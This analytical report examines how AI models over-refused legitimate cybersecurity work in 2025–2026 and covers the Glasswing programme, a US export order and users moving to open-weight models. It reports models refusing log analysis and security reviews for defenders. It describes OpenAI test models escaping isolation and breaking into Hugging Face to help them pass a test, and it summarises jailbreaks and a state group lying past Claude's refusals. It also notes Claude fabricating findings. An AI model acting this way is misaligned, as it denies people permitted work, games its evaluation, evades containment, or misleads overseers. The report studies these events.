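
Developers' figures for over-refusal are much lower, partly because they measure something different. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, used without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to a model), refused only 0.01 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But that test covered 16 policy areas and left out the classifiers that real users encounter. The same model refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles, and Kassianik and colleagues attribute those refusals to its filter.

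SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports refusal rates of 0.0 to 1.1 per cent for harmless cybersecurity tasks across five models from three companies. The test included the usual safeguards, but it classed dual-use requests as ones a model should refuse. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing to help a penetration tester.

Complaints give a different impression, though they don't show how often models refuse. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, filed more than 30 reports that it had treated apparently harmless content as a breach of the company's usage policy, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could inconvenience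 harmless users. It let those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Running the students' prompts through the 2026 models, with their filters on and people checking the labels, would show whether the problem has grown since 2024.

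## Models withheld and switched off, April to July 2026

Besides refusing individual requests, a provider can withhold a whole model from nearly everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought was too good at hacking to release. In June the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all its customers.

### Project Glasswing

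Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash any machine they could connect to. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

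On 7 April Anthropic offered the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. The company hoped to give defenders a *head start*, a period in which they have a capability and attackers do not yet have an equivalent. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

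Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A public release in April would therefore have given the model to attackers and defenders on the same day.

Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people depend on, so that one repair could protect millions. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that large US banks also passed findings on to smaller banks that had no access. But at first the programme's rules required partners to keep their findings inside it. Anthropic began allowing them to share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public only in the weeks before the expansion.

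### Flaws found, verified and fixed

By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla's figure is more informative than most because it counts repairs, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

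Anthropic gave more detail about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587, or 90.6 per cent, were real flaws. Only 1,094 of the real flaws were as serious as the model had estimated, so it had overrated nearly a third of them.

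Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may not have been counted, but several maintainers also had too little time to deal with them all. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding the details.

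In October Anthropic announced much larger totals. Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic called the figures a likely undercount because only some of the partners had answered its survey. Outsiders have little means of checking what partners found in their private code.

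The open-source scans are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a ledger of them. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared two editions of the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source findings | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
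| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | more than 1,600 |

VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure", since only 0.6 per cent of the November findings had a recorded fix. That measure is too harsh, because it includes flaws that nobody had reported to the maintainers who would fix them. In an earlier post, Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck counted 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by September. The 202 recorded fixes are roughly one in ten of those. The ledger probably misses some fixes too, since VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

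Even so, finding flaws had far outpaced fixing them. Report quality may also have varied more than Anthropic's figures suggest. The ledger lists 94.2 per cent of checked findings as real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is only one project, and its reports came through a newer service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

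VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. But the number would also be low if defenders' head start worked, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

Repairs went faster where organisations could fix their own code. Anthropic's May report mentions a tool for business customers that used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that makes security products, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. The programme's greatest benefit may therefore be in partners' own products, for which there is the least public evidence.

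### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose filters sent many cybersecurity requests to the older, less capable Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or supplying it to a foreign person "wherever located". The rule also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign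 employees.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, so it disabled both models for everyone. In the 1990s, by contrast, Netscape could sell Americans a strong browser and everyone else a weak one. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

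Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

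The government removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
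- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it. On 30 June the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its American and foreign partners.

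OpenAI faced similar pressure in the same weeks. At the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official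 told the broadcaster that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details in their first call and that it had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently, as a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The model had identified some known, minor flaws and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models.

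These tests suggest that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new. They do not show what the technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on more difficult code, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, the department's own researchers thought highly of the safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its order.

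The government had some reason to act first and investigate later. Anthropic had said publicly that this kind of model was too dangerous for general release, and officials had just learned that outsiders had got past the barrier. They could not have known within hours how far the technique would go. Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had supplied the legal argument for the order in its own publicity. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

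The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. The reported problem was in Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to organisations Anthropic had selected. The order kept both models from allies as well as rivals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives only the model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

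Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the evidence on 18 June. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

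### What defenders lost during the outage

Many commentators have said the shutdown hurt defenders, but there is little documented harm. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but gave no example. In *Alert*, an article for the security news site SecureWorld, Sivesind (2026) describes an unplanned outage of a tool that some businesses had built into their work. He does not name any business that stopped a scan or delayed a patch because of it.

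The timing limited the damage, because customers had used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for only three days and few can have depended on them. Fable 5's filters were already sending much security work to Opus 4.8, which defenders could still use. At least some Glasswing members also kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed this to Bloomberg. A security team partway through a scan with Mythos Preview could probably have finished it.

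The best-documented foreign loss is ENISA's, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had invited the agency to join Glasswing, but told it after the order that it could no longer have access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA was not yet using the model. In early June the EU still had to set up a secure way to use it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. No European scan is known to have stopped because of the withdrawal.

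Some security experts thought most defenders had little need for the missing models. In BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint complained that people were focusing too much on finding flaws. His team used ordinary language models to write and analyse long technical reports.

The clearest harm to defenders came after the shutdown ended. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's new classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not give a rate. Those blocks affected developers in every country, including the Americans whom the order had not barred from using the model. Anthropic accepted the extra blocks to stop a technique that, by its own account, had produced only routine defensive work.

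### How close GLM-5.2 came to Mythos

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Commentators soon argued that it had made the American limits pointless. Sivesind wrote in a headline that it had "matched Mythos" at finding bugs.

The evidence most often cited for this is a test by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools. It covered one kind of flaw, called an insecure direct object reference. A website has this flaw if, for example, a customer can see someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. Semgrep scored each tool by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws that the tool reports):

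F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent, and Claude Code scored 32 to 37 per cent. A tool would score 39 per cent if it found 39 per cent of the flaws and 39 per cent of its reports were correct. GLM-5.2's result is impressive for a model anyone can download, but Semgrep did not compare it with Mythos. Zhipu claimed broader parity with Mythos on other tests, but Sivesind himself noted that some of those claims lacked independent confirmation, partly because outsiders could not always access Mythos.

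The test also left out the abilities that had worried Anthropic most. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Finding a missing permission check on a website is weak evidence that a model can complete such attacks or combine several flaws in an operating system.

Other comparisons show that the gap depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report, weaker models did as well as Fable 5 because the flaws were simple and the code was already chosen. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, an earlier Semgrep study of whether open models could replicate Mythos's work found that discovering flaws was orders of magnitude harder than verifying them. A model that can confirm a flaw when someone points to it may still fail to find it in millions of lines of code. The study predates GLM-5.2,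 which may have narrowed the gap. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face analyse an attacker's logs after its intrusion in July, but that is a different task from finding unknown flaws.

A direct comparison would give GLM-5.2 and Mythos the same unfamiliar code and computing budget, with no hints, and have people check what each found. It would also have to include exploits, since finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

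GLM-5.2 is probably too large for consumer-grade equipment, although Sivesind writes that anyone can run it on such hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 372 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what a good gaming graphics card has. A criminal group could rent a suitable server, and a foreign intelligence service would have no difficulty running the model.

Even if GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos Preview on the day it came out, Glasswing would have given its partners a 67-day head start. That is much shorter than Anthropic had hoped, but long enough to fix many serious flaws, which took an average of two weeks each. The argument is stronger against the June order. The order's stated purpose was to keep a capability from services such as Chinese military intelligence, and those services could download GLM-5.2 the next day. Whether the order denied them anything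 important depends on how much better Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was than GLM-5.2, and the Semgrep test did not measure that.

### For and against withholding

The argument for Glasswing rests mainly on the slow pace of repairs. When maintainers have more reports than they can handle, extra people looking for flaws add little protection, but extra attackers with the same model could do a great deal of harm because they need only one unfixed flaw. As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If everyone had been able to use Mythos Preview, attackers could have searched for the other 455 themselves. Anthropic could also reverse its decision to withhold the model, but after a release it could not have taken back what attackers learned.

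This argument is weaker for organisations that write their own software. They don't depend on overworked volunteers, and the 2,100 patches that businesses made with Opus 4.7 suggest they could have used a better model immediately. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had access to Mythos Preview in June, many of them already among the best-protected companies in the world. Ordinary business customers could not scan their code with a Mythos model until 21 August, when Anthropic announced the change in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By then they had waited four and a half months, and GLM-5.2 had been public for more than two months.

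Secrecy also meant that few outsiders could test Mythos. Schneier rejected the common belief that it was better than other models at finding flaws, and called the launch "a fantastic PR move". Mozilla's results and the British tests count against his view. If he was right, attackers already had comparable tools, so there was little real head start and withholding Mythos achieved very little. It would also have done less harm to excluded defenders, who could have used those tools too.

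Withholding Mythos Preview in April was probably right, because Anthropic had no adequate filters and maintainers could not keep up. The case for withholding it weakened each month the programme stayed small, and in October Anthropic folded the programme into a broader system of vetted access. The public evidence for the June order is much weaker. The government could reasonably have demanded a fix for Fable 5 while leaving Mythos 5 with the partners using it for defence. The order even barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, some of whom might have helped to repair the safeguards.

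## Blocked users who moved to open-weight models, July to November 2026

About two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse a break-in. The models refused much of the work, and the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Over the next few months, other users also described moving to open-weight models after refusals. These accounts show that some users switch, but they are weak evidence of how common switching is or how often refusals cause it.

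### The break-in and the blocked analysis

The intruder came from an OpenAI test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted to measure the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not intend to release. It had turned off its usual safeguards so that they would not hide the models' abilities. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. The prototype did most of this.

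Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Before its announcement, Hugging Face had to use the log of more than 17,000 actions to work out which credentials the intruder had touched and to separate the actions that had done real damage from the decoys. Hosted models blocked this analysis, and GLM-5.2 completed it.

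Hugging Face did not at first say which models had refused. It named them eleven days later in a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The wording implies that the models did some of the analysis before the team switched.

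Until then, outsiders had to guess which companies' models had refused. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison assumed that the refusals came from Anthropic and OpenAI. He found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to defend against an attack by OpenAI's models. No OpenAI refusal has been confirmed, but a second company may have been involved, because the first disclosure blamed the guardrails of "providers", in the plural.

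Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so these refusals were mistakes by its own standards. They were also more frequent than Kassianik and colleagues' log exercise would suggest. That exercise used a fictional company's logs, whereas Hugging Face submitted large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Low refusal rates in an exercise may therefore not hold in a serious incident, when the material looks most dangerous.

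AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI pointed to a blog post saying it had added Hugging Face to its vetted access programme. This access came after the team had analysed the log, but it may help with the next incident.

### Whether the refusals delayed the response

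Cisco Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but it does not give a source or say how long the delay was. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face described the results of its log analysis on 16 July. The failed attempt with hosted models, the switch and the analysis must therefore have taken place within roughly three days. The analysis took hours, so the delay could have been between a few minutes and a day or two.

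Hugging Face's statement that it did in hours what usually takes days does not show how long the blocked requests delayed its team. The statement compares AI with slower methods, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that would have answered the requests. Measuring the delay would require knowing when the team sent its first blocked request and when GLM-5.2 began to produce useful results.

A delay at this stage could still have done harm, because stolen credentials remain usable until their owner replaces them, and the log analysis helped identify which ones the intruder had touched. Hugging Face limited this danger by also replacing other credentials as a precaution. The refusals probably reduced the company's protection only slightly. They did not prevent it from detecting the intrusion, and there is no sign that they let the intruder do more damage.

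The effect could be much larger elsewhere because, as Cisco Talos points out, most organisations could not have switched so quickly. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Four days after the disclosure, its employee Jeff Boudier published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026).

The advice is sensible, but Hugging Face also benefits when people adopt open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against US restrictions on these models. Delangue said that defenders need tools that will examine malicious code during an incident without risking having their accounts flagged.

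David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This doesn't follow from one successful log analysis, because the limits on American models may still slow attackers down if Chinese models are worse at the tasks attackers want help with.

The incident also supports the case for safeguards. The models that broke in were running without the usual ones, and OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The break-in therefore happened partly because safeguards were missing, although overcautious safeguards later hindered the investigation. Hugging Face concluded that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, which fits these facts better than Sacks's conclusion does.

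### Developers who could not review their own code

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, described a similar experience a few weeks later in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026). He writes that the team behind OpenWorker, a newly released open-source AI agent, wanted a security review of it. The team first used Claude Code with Fable 5, which tried to hand the work to a less capable model. It then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible ways to attack the program and then refused to continue.

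Ng's team completed the review with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says the models helped the team "make progress and gain confidence" in the program's security. This is a single account, and Ng does not say what flaws the models found or how long the change took. Ng was also promoting OpenWorker, which the team used to run the models.

Ng could not think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so a model cannot tell from the code alone whether a request to find flaws in it comes from the team or an attacker. The better argument against the refusal is that an attacker could also have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, in which case the refusal delayed the team without protecting anyone.

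Another single account comes from the product engineer behind techtipsy, who published a complaint on 19 November. After a safeguard in Claude Code stopped a security review, the engineer finished it with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a service hosted in the European Union. The German AI news site KIberblick reports this in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), calling it one person's experience and noting that the post does not name the Claude model.

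A model had refused the engineer before. When a new exploit becomes public, the engineer needs to know whether someone could adapt it to attack the company's product. To find out, the engineer has to ask a model to work on an attack, although the purpose is to decide what to fix.

Anthropic's usage policy allowed the review. The policy, in force since 12 November and quoted by KIberblick, does not prohibit security research on "systems you own or operate". Under the policy, a blocked request is also not in itself a violation. The problem was the filter, which can't check who owns a project. A developer who reads the policy and is then blocked may reasonably conclude that the policy is useless and go elsewhere.

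Some users who meet a refusal can switch to another model from the same provider. The computational biologist Rob Patro wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite a widely used genetics program in another programming language. The model's safeguards rejected the plan at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) reports that earlier rewrites with Opus models had gone fairly smoothly. A user who accepts such an offer loses some capability but stays with a provider that can monitor the work.

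Ng's team could have accepted Anthropic's weaker model too, but chose not to. The team moved partly because of the refusal, and partly because it believed in open models and was confident that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were good enough. People who accept the weaker model have little reason to write about it, so refusals probably lead users to change providers less often than published stories suggest.

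### How often refusals make people switch

These accounts come from experts who knew the alternatives. Ordinary users might react differently. Someone who asks a chatbot about medication, sex or a violent story and gets a refusal could rephrase the question, search the web, give up or look for a chatbot with fewer rules. The effect on safety depends on how many people do each of these.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. Gomes expects some of them to use foreign providers and others to run models on their own computers. He expects more people to stay where someone can check for abuse if a restriction comes with a monitored, affordable alternative.

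The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes cites the more than two million public models that Hugging Face hosted by 2025. Many of these are small variations on others, and the count does not show how many people use them or why.

Download counts come closer, but they don't match the number of users. One person may download a model many times, and automated systems download it again whenever they set up a new server. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. The engineer behind techtipsy used GLM-5.3 on someone else's server and may never have downloaded it. Even an accurate count of users would include people who had never had a request refused.

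AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.2 quickly climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. It also reports that the model nearly matched the leading American ones at a lower price, which would be enough to explain its rise even if no blocked users had switched to it.

Gomes's other main figure comes from a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This is better evidence that people get around bans, although it includes suspicions as well as proven cases. But employers had imposed these bans, and the prohibited tools could include commercial chatbots with their usual filters, so some employees may have been moving towards a provider's safeguards.

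To observe switching directly, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a refusal, and compare them with similar people whose requests went through. A provider can see that a customer left soon after a refusal, but not where the customer went. Services like OpenRouter can see when someone changes models but may not know that a refusal came first. None of the figures Gomes cites measures switching after a refusal, so they can't support an estimate of how many refused users move to open-weight models.

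Companies' reasons for adopting Chinese models are better documented. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that both start-ups and large companies were choosing these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

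Refusals were not among those main reasons. They may still matter in security work, where the filters are strictest, and a company might count fewer refusals as part of what makes a model "work well". But most of the growth in the use of Chinese models would probably have happened without the filters, so attributing all of it to safety restrictions would greatly overestimate the harm they do.

### What users lose and gain

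The consequences depend on where the new model runs as well as on which model it is.

| | Commercial hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented service | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | The provider | Usually the service | The user |
| Who watches for misuse | The provider | Depends on the service | The user |
| Crisis help | The provider can add it | Depends on the service | Only what the model learned in training |
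| Who can change or withdraw the model | The provider | The service, but the user can run the same model elsewhere | The user |
| Main practical difficulty | Refusals | Limited dedicated capacity | Hardware and skilled staff |

**Monitoring and abuse detection.** A commercial provider can notice that a thief is using a customer's account, or that an AI agent has started to behave dangerously. Someone who runs a model without a provider has to watch for these problems alone, which is difficult even for experts. OpenAI has a large security team, but it did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face intrusion until six days after the intrusion had ended.

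Open-weight models may have safeguards, but these can be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's researchers accept that the model can also help defenders. When a model rarely refuses requests, an intruder who takes control of its owner's system will also meet few refusals.

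Crisis help matters less to a security team than to people who turn to a chatbot for company or advice. A provider can run a classifier that looks for signs that a user may be suicidal and shows them a helpline number. That classifier is a separate program, so it does not come with the model's files. The model may still have learned to suggest a helpline, but people also share altered versions with the refusals removed. A change meant to make a model answer questions about malware could also weaken its response to a person in danger.

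Users gain the most privacy if they run the model themselves, as Hugging Face did. The engineer behind techtipsy gained less because the company hosting GLM-5.3 could presumably see the code. The engineer still avoided Anthropic's conditions for an exemption.

Whoever downloads a model decides what it may do, and nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June, whereas a company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 would have been technically able to keep using it through any later ban or dispute. Cisco Talos adds that providers often update hosted models without notice, which can change how a model handles a task that a security team relies on.

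Keeping control of a model by running it in-house is expensive. Commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a large server could do anything similar. Another replied that four "sparks", probably Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of analysis. If so, many businesses could afford it, but they would still need someone to set up and maintain the machines.

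Cisco Talos describes several ways to share or reduce this burden. A company can rent servers from a service that runs any model the customer chooses and adds no refusals. Dedicated servers are often in short supply, though, and on shared ones the company may again face filters and worries about data. Several companies in the same industry could also jointly fund and govern a model. They would have to agree on rules for its use, and if an attack hit the whole industry, they would all need the model at once.

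Another option is to keep a hosted model for most work and automatically send whatever it refuses to a smaller open-weight model. This is cheap and would have suited Hugging Face, but it also overrides correct refusals. If a malicious web page tricks a company's AI agent into attacking the company's own network, the hosted model might refuse, and the open-weight model might then carry out the attack. A company could avoid this by having a person approve each transfer, though this would be somewhat slower.

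A trained security team that handles stolen data can be safer running a model on its own machines. A lonely teenager who moves to an altered chatbot gains some privacy but may lose the only system that would have detected a crisis. An average across all users would hide this difference, even if someone had measured how many of them move.

### Restricting the alternative

Blocked users could have fewer models to switch to. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. In November, the House chairs recommended a narrower measure, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They called the spread of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years.

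In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), the analyst Justin Sherman considers what would have happened if the United States had already banned Chinese models. Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused its requests. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain *backdoors*, hidden flaws that someone can exploit later, but warns that the harm from a ban might become clear only during an emergency.

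Sherman overstates the case by writing that a ban would have left Hugging Face unable to defend its networks. The company had already detected the intrusion, and its staff could have analysed the log more slowly or tried an open-weight model from another country. Sherman's argument is stronger for operators of sensitive infrastructure, such as power and water companies, which the House chairs want to keep away from Chinese models. Many of them would struggle to find a substitute during an attack.

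The chairs also recommended building up American open models. Defenders could fall back on these without risking a Chinese backdoor or having a provider refuse their requests, but attackers could download them too.

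## Whether limits on hosted models slowed attackers, 2025 to 2026

Filters aimed at criminals also hindered Hugging Face and other defenders. This loss of protection was justified only if the filters also stopped, slowed or exposed some attackers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and easy to misread because people use "safeguards" to mean three different things.

### Refusing, monitoring and closing accounts

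A provider can refuse a request. It can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, often after the model has answered them, and close an attacker's account. A refusal can prevent harm, but the model or filter has to judge from what it has seen so far. Monitoring can cover weeks of activity, though the attacker may do damage in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's refusals by lying about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September 2025. Over the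 next ten days, the company closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Banning the group's accounts may have protected some of the other targets, but some of those attacks would probably have failed anyway. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group had also built its system mainly around open-source hacking tools and could perhaps have switched to another model. Anthropic could not have seen such a switch because it cannot monitor other companies' models. Monitoring its own model did allow it to warn victims, which refusing requests alone would not have done.

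Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Many of these users therefore probably received some help before they lost access.

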